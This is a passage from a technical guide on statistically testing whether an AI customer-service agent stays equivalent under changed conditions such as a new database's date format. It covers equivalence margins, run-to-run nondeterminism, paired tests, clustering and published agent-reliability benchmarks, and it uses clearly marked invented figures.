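The method also does not guarantee that the requests in a setting can expose a fault. For example, swapping the day and month turns about 36% of the dates in a year into a different valid date, so a developer who sends only ten requests per setting to save money will have about three or four that could reveal the problem.

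### How large a difference to allow

Few developers state an equivalence margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that claimed a compressed model, one shrunk to run more cheaply, was equivalent to the original. None had declared a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number they had measured afterwards.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service agreement, instead of choosing a round number. Five percentage points is a round number, so the shop has to show where it comes from. One way is to work it out from the cost of errors. Suppose the new database saves the shop €40,000 a year, the agent decides 100,000 requests a year, and a wrong decision costs €8 on average to put right (invented figures). The extra errors cancel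 the saving when their share reaches

40,000 ÷ (100,000 × 8) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

If each error cost €20, the margin would be 2 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, likewise advises a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. This calculation leaves out what customers lose when the agent wrongly refuses them.

The permitted difference can also be based on how much results vary between people. Suppose two experienced clerks decide the same 400 requests, one gets 93% right and the other 89%, and the shop has never minded which of them handles a request. The shop therefore already tolerates a difference of four percentage points. The developer must not use the share of requests on which the clerks disagree because, as with outcome flips, it can be high even when the success rates are equal.

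The developer can also set the permitted difference by comparing the agent with what it replaced. If the staff who did the work before decided 84% of requests correctly, an agent that falls from 90% to just above 85% is still slightly better than they were. Medical researchers reason similarly when they test whether a gentler treatment is good enough to replace the usual one. To put its own margin for an AI model in context, *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial in children with pneumonia that compared lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic with higher doses and longer courses, and allowed a difference of 8 percentage points. The trial is a respectable precedent for the procedure, but an acceptable difference for pneumonia treatment can't justify one for refunds. If the developer compares each new version only with the last and allows it to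 be almost five points worse, accuracy can fall by nearly 20 points over four updates, so the developer should keep comparing with the original reference condition.

The pneumonia trial tested only for non-inferiority, meaning that the new treatment was not worse by the margin or more. Equivalence limits the difference in both directions. Even an eight-point improvement in the shop's agent can be a warning. For instance, the agent might be able to see in the new database what staff had already decided.

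A margin chosen after the results are in cannot show whether a difference is acceptable, because some margin is large enough for any result. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared eight models with human respondents on a question about affordable housing. With a margin of 0.10, no model counted as equivalent to people. One did at 0.15 and at 0.20, and two did at 0.25. The researchers had fixed the margin at 0.20 beforehand and kept to it. If they had chosen it after seeing the results, they could have reported zero, one or two equivalent models from the same data.

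Statisticians have valid methods for computing a margin from the data, and *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops the theory. Such a margin shows how large a difference the test can rule out, but not whether the shop can accept that difference. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) handles this well by reporting the smallest margin each comparison would support and calling it a description, so that readers can compare it with their own.

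The same paper shows why a developer should check in advance that her test is precise enough. The permitted difference was 0.02 in either direction on a score from 0 to 1, which gives a band 0.04 wide. For some comparisons the range of uncertainty was at least 0.045 wide, too wide to fit inside that band, so those comparisons could not have shown equivalence whatever the result.

### Where the operating domain ends

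For changes that come in degrees, the developer can find the edge of the operating domain by increasing the disturbance until performance fails. She could, for example, add more and more typing errors to the 400 requests (invented results):

| Characters mistyped | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% | 89% | 87% | 83% | 71% |

The loss is three points at 10% and seven at 15%, so it passes the margin somewhere in between. She can test smaller steps in that range, or set the limit at 10% and have the agent pass messages above it to staff. AESIA notes that systems may be less robust near the border of their domain, which is a reason to test more requests there than in the middle.

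Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes a commercial version of this method. Advai gives a model difficult inputs until it fails or responds in unintended ways. These inputs include difficulties a person could predict, such as a foggy or rotated image, and small, unexpected variations that an attacker might exploit. Advai uses the failures to derive operational limits beyond which the system is likely to fail, and managers use these limits to decide where to deploy it.

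This is the vendor's own account, and it contains no figures. It does not report the strength at which any system failed or whether the limits held in use, so it illustrates the method without showing that it works. Advai acknowledges that the testing is not exhaustive, that it needs repeating as conditions change, and that someone in the customer's organisation has to judge the failures against the risk the organisation will accept.

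A limit found this way is also only approximate. Wan and Wang found that 11% to 14% of the questions that had passed all the single-change tests and all the strongest combinations failed under some other combination, usually one involving a milder change. A system that passes at 10% typing errors may therefore still fail on some requests at 5%. The limit may also be lower in Spanish than in English. Some factors, such as language and model, have no scale, so the developer can only list the ones she has tested.

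She can also define the domain too narrowly. A claim that the agent works for correctly spelled English messages about a single item bought less than 12 days ago may be true and well tested. But if only one request in 12 fits that description, the shop learns almost nothing about the other eleven. Publishing the share of last month's requests that fell inside the domain would show how narrow it is.

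The opposite mistake is to claim that the agent works for any customer, in any language, with any order database. Tests in English and Spanish on two databases can't support such a broad claim, and a single failure in Polish would disprove it. The developer could instead limit the claim to the two languages and two databases she tested and send everything else to staff. If the shop later wants the agent to answer in Polish, she can run the 400 requests in Polish and then extend the claim.

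## Telling a real change from ordinary variation

Suppose the developer runs the refund agent twice on the same 400 requests, with the same database, instructions and model, and 36 requests succeed in one run but fail in the other (all figures for the agent are invented). If she had switched to the new database between the runs, she might have blamed it for all 36. So she has to measure the agent's repeatability before she can test her claim about month-first dates.

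### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same request gets the same answer every time.

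Even when a language model always picks the most probable token, it often gives different answers to the same prompt, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and the rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The computer returns zero, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. Such small errors matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a pair of runs in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in the first, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the second. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the two answers can also differ.

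Rounding wouldn't make results vary between runs if the computer always added in the same order. Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order to how a graphics chip schedules its parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation incomplete, since it repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got an identical result each time. It mainly blames batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. Batch size depends on traffic, so the refund agent's reply to one customer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

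The Lab gave a Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The Lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

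This remedy slows the model down. With a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the remedy and 42 seconds after the Lab improved one component. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the same approach. The remedy does not guarantee the same answer on a different chip or software version, and a developer who rents a model from a supplier can't install the remedy on the supplier's servers.

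Differences in hardware can change a model's success rate as well as its wording. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model's success rate on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations with a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. On a set of 500 problems, the 16-bit standard deviation was only about 1 point. They recommend using 32-bit calculation when reporting a single run at temperature zero, and otherwise doing several runs with random sampling and reporting the average with error bars.

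*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds updates to drivers and software libraries to the list of causes, but argues against making models deterministic. One drawback of a deterministic test is that it produces only one answer per request, so a refund that the agent approved on a near-tie looks the same as one it would approve every time. The developer would also still need statistics to compare two databases, because a date in a new format is a new input and can tip a near-tie either way, even if the agent reads the date correctly.

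Small differences can grow larger with agents, because each step builds on the last. Agents' tools also add variation. Xu's *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists tool failures and changing environments among the things that make agents hard to evaluate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts by agents to fix software bugs. An agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Scores on a single task can vary far more. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

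### Five successes in a row

If the agent decides 90% of requests correctly, and one outcome does not affect the next, its chance of getting five in a row right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A shop that receives five requests an hour should therefore expect at least one wrong decision in about two of every five hours.

When an agent receives the same request five times, its chance of succeeding every time depends on how its errors are spread across requests. If every request has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, that chance is 59%. But if the agent always gets nine out of ten requests right and always gets the tenth wrong, a randomly chosen request has a 90% chance of succeeding all five times. Running each request once can't distinguish these two agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes an outcome-consistency score that averages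 (2p − 1)² over all requests, where p is a request's success rate across repeated runs. The first agent would score 0.64 and the second would score 1.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends that testers run each task several times and consider also reporting the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and the chance that all k do. For an agent with a 90% chance of success on every request, these are 99.999% and 59% when k is five. The first figure suits a programmer who can try five solutions and keep one that works. The shop needs the second figure, because a customer with a valid claim should get the refund on every run.

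### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A conventional significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the change made no difference. This probability is the p-value, and testers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 5%. A higher value may mean that there is no difference, or that the test was too small to detect one.

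Suppose the developer tests only 20 requests. With the old database 18 succeed, and with the new one 15 do, because five change from success to failure and two from failure to success. The success rate has fallen from 90% to 75%, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.45). Treating "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence would therefore make it easier to pass by testing fewer requests.

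In a very large test, even trivial differences can become statistically significant. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) stored part of a large Llama model's working memory in a more compact number format and tested the model on 20,282 questions. Its success rate fell by 0.29 percentage points (p = 0.025). Based on the standard error they report, the true drop is probably between 0.06 and 0.52 points, which would not matter to a shop with a five-point margin.

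### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the equivalence margin. The developer can claim equivalence only if the data contradict this assumption. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. For the refund agent, one test checks whether the data rule out a drop of five points or more in the success rate due to the new database, and the other checks whether they rule out a rise of five points or more. The developer may claim equivalence if both changes are ruled out at the 5% level.

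The developer can get the same answer more quickly by computing a 90% confidence interval for the difference, which is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true difference in 90% of repeated tests. The agent passes if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of the more familiar 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end of the range.

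Suppose the 400 requests give the following invented results.

| | Succeeds with month-first dates | Fails with month-first dates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with day-first dates | 326 | 26 | 352 |
| Fails with day-first dates | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Total | 346 | 54 | 400 |

The success rate falls from 88% to 86.5%, a difference of (20 − 26) ÷ 400 = −1.5 percentage points. Only the 46 requests that flipped contribute to it. Its standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically stray from its true value by chance, is

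√[(46/400 − 0.015²) ÷ 400] = 0.0169, or about 1.69 percentage points.

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of −1.5, from about −4.3 to +1.3. This is within a margin of five points, so the developer can claim equivalence. She can't at a margin of three points, because a true drop of four would still be compatible with her results. With the same proportions in only 100 requests, the interval would be twice as wide, from about −7.1 to +4.1, and she couldn't claim equivalence even at a margin of five points.

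A failed equivalence test can mean either that the two conditions differ or that the data are inconclusive. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a robotics study, compares robots that refine each movement in several calculation steps with robots that use one step, and sets an equivalence margin of three percentage points. It calls the result "equivalent" if the 90% interval lies inside the margin, "different" if it lies completely outside, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For the refund agent, a three-point margin gives "inconclusive", so the developer needs more data before she can claim either equivalence or a difference.

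Researchers cannot always collect enough data to show equivalence. The robotics researchers could show it in simulation for most of the larger models, but with physical robots, 400 trials of each method per model were too few. They reported that multi-step calculation had no consistent advantage in the real world, but did not claim that the methods were equivalent.

The developer got a narrow interval by comparing the two outcomes for each request. If she had used only the totals, as if she had tested 400 requests on one database and a different 400 on the other, the standard error would have been 2.36 points and the interval would have run from −5.4 to +2.4. The agent would then have failed, even with the same results. To pair the outcomes, she has to store each one under an identifier for its request. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand work over to tools,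 had 5,000 test cases but had not linked their outcomes across conditions. It could compare only the averages of three runs, and it calls its equivalence claim suggestive.

The simple formula for the standard error is unreliable when there are few flips. If no request flipped, it would give a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the developer knows the difference exactly. The robotics researchers avoided this by using Newcombe's method, which gives a sensible range even then. One of their models failed all 100 attempts at a task with both methods, and the interval for the difference was −2.6 to +2.6 points. With a margin of three points, this result would count as equivalent even though the model never succeeded at the task.

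### When only worsening counts

To test only for non-inferiority, as the pneumonia trial did, the developer runs one of the two one-sided tests and checks the lower end of the interval. The refund agent passes with a five-point margin because −4.3 is above −5. If the interval ran from +4 to +10, the agent would still pass this test but fail the equivalence test.

A non-inferiority test is enough for a shop that wants to know whether the new database will cause more wrong decisions. It can't show that results are the same or detect a suspicious improvement. The developer has to choose between a non-inferiority test and an equivalence test before she sees the results.

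Kübler and colleagues also test in one direction only, but they ask whether significantly more than half of the requests that flipped went from success to failure (a one-sided version of McNemar's test). For the refund agent, 26 of 46 did. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, 26 or more would go to failure about 23% of the time, so the result is not significant. This test is an efficient way to find damage when engineers compare many versions of a model. However, it starts from the assumption of no difference, so passing it only means "no significant difference", and the developer also needs the interval.

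### How many flips the database caused

The success rate fell by only 1.5 points, but 46 of the 400 outcomes (11.5%) flipped. Anyone claiming that each customer gets the same decision would have to account for all 46. Between the two unchanged runs, 36 outcomes (9%) flipped, so most of the 46 could have flipped without the new database.

The excess is ten flips, or 2.5 percentage points, but this number is uncertain. If the two counts were independent, the 90% interval for the excess would run from about −1 to +6 points, so the new date format may have flipped anywhere from zero to 24 requests. More unchanged runs would make the 9% figure more precise.

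The subtraction also doesn't show which requests the database affected. To find out, the developer can take the 26 that flipped to failure and run each five more times with each database, which takes about 43 minutes at ten seconds per run. Some will now succeed with the new database because they first failed by chance. A request that succeeds all five times with day-first dates and fails all five times with month-first dates almost certainly has a real problem, and she can check whether the agent could misread its purchase date.

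Kübler and colleagues show that the flip rate is an unreliable alarm for damage to a model, though some researchers have suggested using it as one. When they reran a smaller Llama model on 25,282 questions with the same command, 1.3% of the outcomes flipped. Changing the software or the hardware setup flipped 2.4% to 2.8%, while the overall success rate moved by less than 0.2 points. They also tested two ways of compressing the model. One flipped 8.7% of outcomes and left the success rate practically unchanged. The other flipped 9.0% and lowered the success rate by 0.79 points, far more than chance could explain. A developer who watched only the flip rates would have missed this difference in success rate.

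A flip rate therefore can't replace the comparison of success rates. But for a claim about individual decisions, the number to report is how much the flip rate exceeds the rate between unchanged runs, with its own margin.

Unchanged runs can also reveal faults in the test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran the original model twice on every prompt and checked that the average difference in quality between the two runs was close to zero. The two runs had the same outcome on only 31 of 40 hard mathematics and programming tasks. He also included a speed-up technique that in theory produces exactly the same distribution of answers as the original model, so any difference in its scores would point to a fault in the experiment. This check exposed two defects during development that would otherwise have looked like changes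 in quality. The refund developer could similarly send the old database's records, unaltered, through the software she wrote to test the new one.

### More runs or more requests

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs makes the comparison more precise by reducing prediction noise. It doesn't reduce data noise, because every run uses the same 400 requests, and a different 400 might have included more dates that the agent misreads.

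The refund results allow a rough separation of prediction noise from data noise. The comparison between databases has a variance of about 0.115 per request in the standard error formula. The comparison between two unchanged runs has a variance of 36/400 = 0.09, which is all prediction noise. If the agent is equally erratic with both date formats, the remaining 0.025 is data noise. Running each condition four times and averaging the results would cut the prediction noise from 0.09 to 0.0225 and the standard error from 1.69 points to about 1.09. More repetition could not bring the standard error below about 0.8 points.

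Testing four times as many requests once each would take the same computing time and lower the standard error to 0.85, because new requests reduce both kinds of noise. But someone would have to write the correct decision for each of the 1,200 additional requests, while repeated runs need no new answers. Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two, as it is here, so repetition is often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models that each solve about half the problems must be 11 percentage points to be significant if the tester compares only their totals. Pairing the results lowers this to about 8 points, and pairing and averaging together lower it to 2 to 4.

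The developer should work out the number of requests before the test. That number depends on the margin, how often outcomes flip, and the true difference, which she has to guess. The table shows how many requests would give her a 90% chance of demonstrating equivalence if 11.5% of outcomes flip and she runs each condition once.

| Equivalence margin | If the new database makes no difference | If it lowers the success rate by 1.5 points |
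|---|---|---|
| 5 points | About 500 requests | About 800 requests |
| 3 points | About 1,400 requests | About 4,400 requests |

With 400 requests and a margin of five, she had about an 80% chance of passing even if the database made no difference. A developer who can't run as many tests as the table calls for has to accept a higher risk of an inconclusive result or justify a wider margin before testing. Kaplan describes precision as the tester's choice, with more precision requiring more prompts. His 220 prompts gave an interval of ±0.11 on a seven-point quality scale, and he estimates that ±0.05 would have taken about 1,100.

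Testers can reduce the work by leaving out test cases whose outcome never flips, since these add nothing to the evidence about a difference. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times, with some randomness, on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose outcome never flipped. Dropping these questions cut the work by almost half and kept more than 85% of the flips that two compressed versions of the model caused.

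Dropping the stable requests is riskier for the refund agent. Random variation flips requests that were already close calls, but a misread date can flip a request that the agent used to get right every time, so the developer might drop the requests that the new database breaks. She would also have to restate the margin, because six extra failures are 1.5% of 400 requests but 3% of 200.

### Test cases that resemble each other

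All these calculations assume that the 400 requests are independent. Suppose the developer instead wrote 100 situations and worded each in four ways. If the agent misreads the date in one version, it will probably misread it in the other three, so the 400 results contain less information than 400 independent results would.

Statisticians call such groups clusters. With clusters of equal size m, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.5 and each cluster has four wordings, the variance is 2.5 times as large, and the 400 requests give only as much information as 160 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.69 to 2.68 points and the interval becomes −5.9 to +2.9, so the agent no longer passes at five points.

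*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which adapts Kaplan's method, deals with this problem by resampling whole questions. For the refund agent, the developer would draw 100 situations at random from her 100, allowing repeats, and keep all four wordings of each. She would compute the difference in success rates, repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 90% of the results. She doesn't need to estimate ρ, because the clusters stay intact in every draw. Ignoring the clusters can cause a large error. The same paper cites Messing's (2026) finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

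Different wordings are still useful, since customers phrase the same problem in many ways. But the developer should count situations rather than wordings, and should add a new situation before adding a fifth wording of an existing one. Real requests can form clusters too, for example when one customer writes six times about the same order.

### Claims about many conditions

Suppose the developer wants to claim that the agent gives equivalent results with ten different databases. She plans each test to have a 90% chance of passing if the database makes no difference. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten pass is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so an agent that does give equivalent results with all ten will probably fail at least one test. For the 15 settings of the pairwise plan, the chance of passing them all would be about 21%.

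To have a 90% chance of passing all ten tests, she needs about a 99% chance of passing each, which takes roughly 800 requests per condition instead of 500. Tests that share the same requests and reference run are not independent, so the chance of passing all of them is usually higher than the product of the individual chances.

However, if the agent happens to do unusually well in a shared reference run, every changed condition will look worse than it is. In a pilot study with a single reference run, Kaplan found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different conditions on the same prompt. Comparing each condition with the average of two reference runs reduced the correlation to 0.12.

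If the claim is that the agent works with all ten databases, she can test each one at the usual 5% level without a correction. If that claim is false, at least one database truly breaks the margin, and that database has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. But if she advertises whichever databases pass, she needs a stricter test, because when all ten lie exactly at the margin, the chance that at least one passes by luck can reach 40%. One option is Holm's method, which *When One Step Is Enough* uses when it looks for differences on four separate tasks. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, before comparing them with 5%.

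Pooling all the conditions into one average gives a narrow interval but can hide large changes. One of the robots in that study succeeded in 59.8% of its real-world trials with several calculation steps and 63.2% with one. On individual tasks, its success at opening a drawer rose from 81% to 97%, while its success at closing an oven fell from 92% to 75%. The refund agent's developer would likewise need to set a separate margin for people who buy electronics, because a margin for the overall average doesn't protect them.

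She can look for faults in more conditions than she claims equivalence for. She could run the 15 pairwise settings with 400 requests each to find combinations that fail badly, without claiming equivalence for them. She could then write about 800 new requests for the two or three conditions the shop is certain to meet and test her equivalence claim on those. The requests should be new because the agent may do better on the old ones than on customers' requests if she fixed it after seeing its failures.

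## Testing under changed operating conditions

Once the refund agent's developer has set the margin and the number of requests, she can test the new database. She changes one factor and confirms that the correct answers to the requests haven't changed. She then runs the same requests in both conditions and compares the results request by request. After that, she can combine changes. A mistake at any of these steps can make the agent look better or worse than it is.

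### One change, the same requests

To isolate the effect of the date format, the developer copies her 400 test orders into the new database instead of picking 400 new orders from it. She then logs the dates as the agent receives them, to check that no software between the database and the agent is converting them back to day-first order. If it were, both runs would test the old format and the agent would pass easily.

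If she runs the old database on Monday and the new one on Friday, and the model's supplier updates its servers on Wednesday, the results will reflect both changes. She can avoid this by sending each request to both databases within a few minutes, in random order. She also has to restore the order records after every run. Otherwise, a refund the agent pays in the first run will still be on record in the second, and the right decision will be to refuse.

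The new date format shouldn't change any right decision, but a move to a new database may also change what the records contain. If the move drops the field that marks sale items, the new record won't show that the shop doesn't owe a refund on a discounted jumper. A clerk should therefore decide a sample of the requests from the new records alone, without seeing what the agent did. If the clerk's decisions differ from the original answers, the developer has changed the facts in the records as well as their format.

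In the earlier comparison, 26 requests went from success to failure and 20 went the other way. Because the developer stored the results in pairs, she can look for a pattern in these flips. About 36% of purchase dates, or 144 of the 400, are still valid dates with the day and month swapped. The flips might divide like this (invented figures):

| | Dates with two valid readings (144) | Other dates (256) |
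|---|---|---|
| Success to failure | 17 | 9 |
| Failure to success | 7 | 13 |
| Change in success rate | −6.9 points | +1.6 points |

The overall drop was 1.5 points, but it was nearly seven points among the requests where the agent could misread the date. If each of the 24 flips were equally likely to go either way, 17 or more would be from success to failure only about 3% of the time. This is decent evidence of a real fault, provided she chose the split before the test, because with enough splits to choose from, one will look bad by chance.

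AESIA recommends a similar sequence, in which the provider sets objectives and metrics, plans and runs the experiments, analyses and interprets the results, and then decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider may add metrics, rethink the experiments or correct the analysis, and repeats the cycle until the goal is reached. Taken literally, this lets the provider redesign the test until the system passes. In the guide's example of a staff promotion system, the provider keeps every round of experiments in version control next to the model version. This is a partial safeguard, because an auditor could at least count the failed rounds.

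### When the disturbance changes the right answer

Changing a text without changing the right answer is harder than changing a date format. AESIA's test of the system for detecting false reports randomly replaces 5% of the words in each report, to keep single words from causing a report to be misclassified. The replacements come from a general Spanish vocabulary, and AESIA's listed steps don't include checking that the original label is still correct.

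Suppose a report has 100 words, three of which decide its meaning, such as "not", "stole" and "yesterday". Replacing five words at random hits at least one of the three with a probability of

1 − (95 × 94 × 93) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.144.

Out of 1,000 altered reports, about 144 will therefore have lost a deciding word. A careful detector that changes its classification in half of those cases would look fragile, with 7% of its results changed, while a useless detector that classified reports by word count would show no changes.

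The label raises a further difficulty, because whether a report is false depends on what happened, which the tester can't determine from the text alone. If the test turns "phone" into "bicycle" in a true report of a theft, the new text describes a theft that never took place, so the tester can't simply keep the label "true". Random words also produce sentences that nobody would write, such as "the man took my Thursday", and a detector that flags them as suspicious is arguably working correctly.

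The tester can leave the words that carry the meaning unchanged and limit the replacements to synonyms and typing errors. Then someone who hasn't seen the classifications should read the altered reports and mark those whose meaning has changed. If there are too many to read, that person can check a random sample. When 100 sampled reports have all kept their meaning, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the altered reports have lost it. She also has to record how many reports she removed, since removing awkward cases after seeing the results would improve any system's score.

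### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues, whose outcome-consistency score appeared in the discussion of repeated runs, conducted the broadest recent experiment on agents under changed conditions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA contains 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In tau-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 tau-bench tasks whose answers other researchers had verified.

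Each agent first did every task five times with nothing changed. Temperature was zero wherever the model allowed it, so for those models the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and batching. Then came three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each task in five ways, imitating people who type carelessly.
- The test software made calls to tools fail with a probability of 0.2, mostly through timeouts, server errors and messages that the agent had sent too many requests.
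- The tools changed their formats. In one tau-bench example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. Some of the dates changed to the American order, much as in the shop's new database.

For each kind of change, robustness is the success rate under the change divided by the success rate without it, with a ceiling of 1:

R = min(changed success rate ÷ original success rate, 1).

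The outcome-consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the task's success rate. A task that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The study also compares the agent's actions between runs, with one score for how often it takes each kind of action and another for the sequence of actions. If the refund agent looks up the order and then the courier's record in one run, and reverses these steps in the next, the first score is perfect and the second is not. A further score measures how much cost and time vary.

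The table gives the range of scores across the 15 agents. The scores for both benchmarks together come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and those for GAIA come from the university's *Benchmark* page.

| Score | Both benchmarks | GAIA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81–1.00 | 0.62–1.00 (14 of 15 agents at least 0.95) |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
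| Robustness to rewording | 0.76–0.96 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.58–0.84 |

Most agents handled faults and new formats well, but they differed much more in how well they handled reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a failed tool seems a bigger obstacle than a casually worded request. They suggest that rewording hurts performance more on GAIA because a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. In tau-bench only a few sequences of actions are valid, so rewording had little effect on most of the newest models. The refund agent's work is more like tau-bench, which is mildly encouraging for the shop.

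The high scores for faults are partly due to the test's design. According to the study's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before it passes an error to the agent. An error therefore reaches the agent in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would get at least one error in about 19% of tasks. This rate is plausible for a well-maintained system, but a shop that relies on a courier's website with an outage every Sunday afternoon needs a harsher test.

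The rewording has the opposite weakness, because it can change the task. Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only filter they describe removes formatting debris and very short texts. One of their printed examples originally asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the reworded version names Paris, which saves the agent two steps. In another, a customer's "3 checked bags" become three bags "with me", which could be hand luggage. That example comes from a more conversational style than the one behind the main results, but it shows that a model can drop a fact while rephrasing. Some of the differences between agents may therefore come from changed tasks.

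Low consistency is the most important finding for equivalence. On GAIA, the agent with the lowest success rate, 12.9%, ties for the highest consistency score because it repeatedly fails the same tasks, so a consistency score alone doesn't show whether an agent is good. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the GAIA tasks, but Princeton University's *Agent* page for it gives an overall consistency of only 0.61 there, against 0.84 on tau-bench, so a developer can't assume that a consistency score from one kind of work applies to another.

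The number of runs also affects the score. If a task's true chance of success is p and the tester runs it K times, the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) ÷ K.

For a refund agent with a 90% chance of success on every request, the long-run consistency score is 0.64, but five runs give 0.71 on average. Two developers who use different numbers of runs will therefore get different scores for equally consistent agents. Scores from different versions of the study aren't comparable either, because Rabanser and colleagues corrected the formula after readers pointed out an error. The original formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, and it produced the range of 30% to 75% in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post about the first version.

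They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. Newer models' ratings matched their overall success rates better, but on tau-bench most models' ratings did little to identify which tasks they had got wrong. A shop that plans to have the agent pass doubtful requests to staff should therefore test whether it reports lower confidence on the requests it gets wrong. They used another model to check for broken rules, and the most common violations on tau-bench were charges and refunds of the wrong amount.

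Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose much faster than reliability. It is uncertain how far this applies elsewhere, since the study covers two benchmarks and uses one set of surrounding software for each. The study also deliberately excludes attacks, so a robustness score of 1.00 does not measure how a system handles a customer who lies about his parcel.

### What a ratio of success rates hides

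The refund agent succeeded on 352 requests with the old database and 346 with the new one, so its robustness score would be 346 ÷ 352 = 0.983. This looks almost perfect, but the score would be the same if only six requests had changed outcome instead of the 46 that did. It also doesn't show the nearly seven-point drop for dates that can be read two ways.

If the numbers were reversed, the ratio would be 1.017 but the score would be capped at 1, so it would not show any suspicious improvement.

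A ratio also depends on how well the system did to begin with. On the tau-bench tasks, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives this small 2024 model a robustness score of 0.98, slightly above the 0.97 on Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page. But Claude 3 Haiku had few successes to lose, since it succeeded on 20.5% of attempts, compared with 79.5% for GPT-5.5. A buyer who ranked the two by robustness would choose the model that fails on most attempts.

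With 26 tasks, a change in just a few results can cause a large drop in the ratio. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page lists a rewording score of 0.872 and an original success rate of 60.3% for the model. Its success rate under rewording was therefore about 52.6%, a loss of 7.7 points, or the equivalent of two tasks. Testing five versions of each task makes the estimate steadier but doesn't add new situations. Anyone who publishes a ratio should also report the two success rates, the number of tasks and the number of flips in each direction.

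### The software around the model

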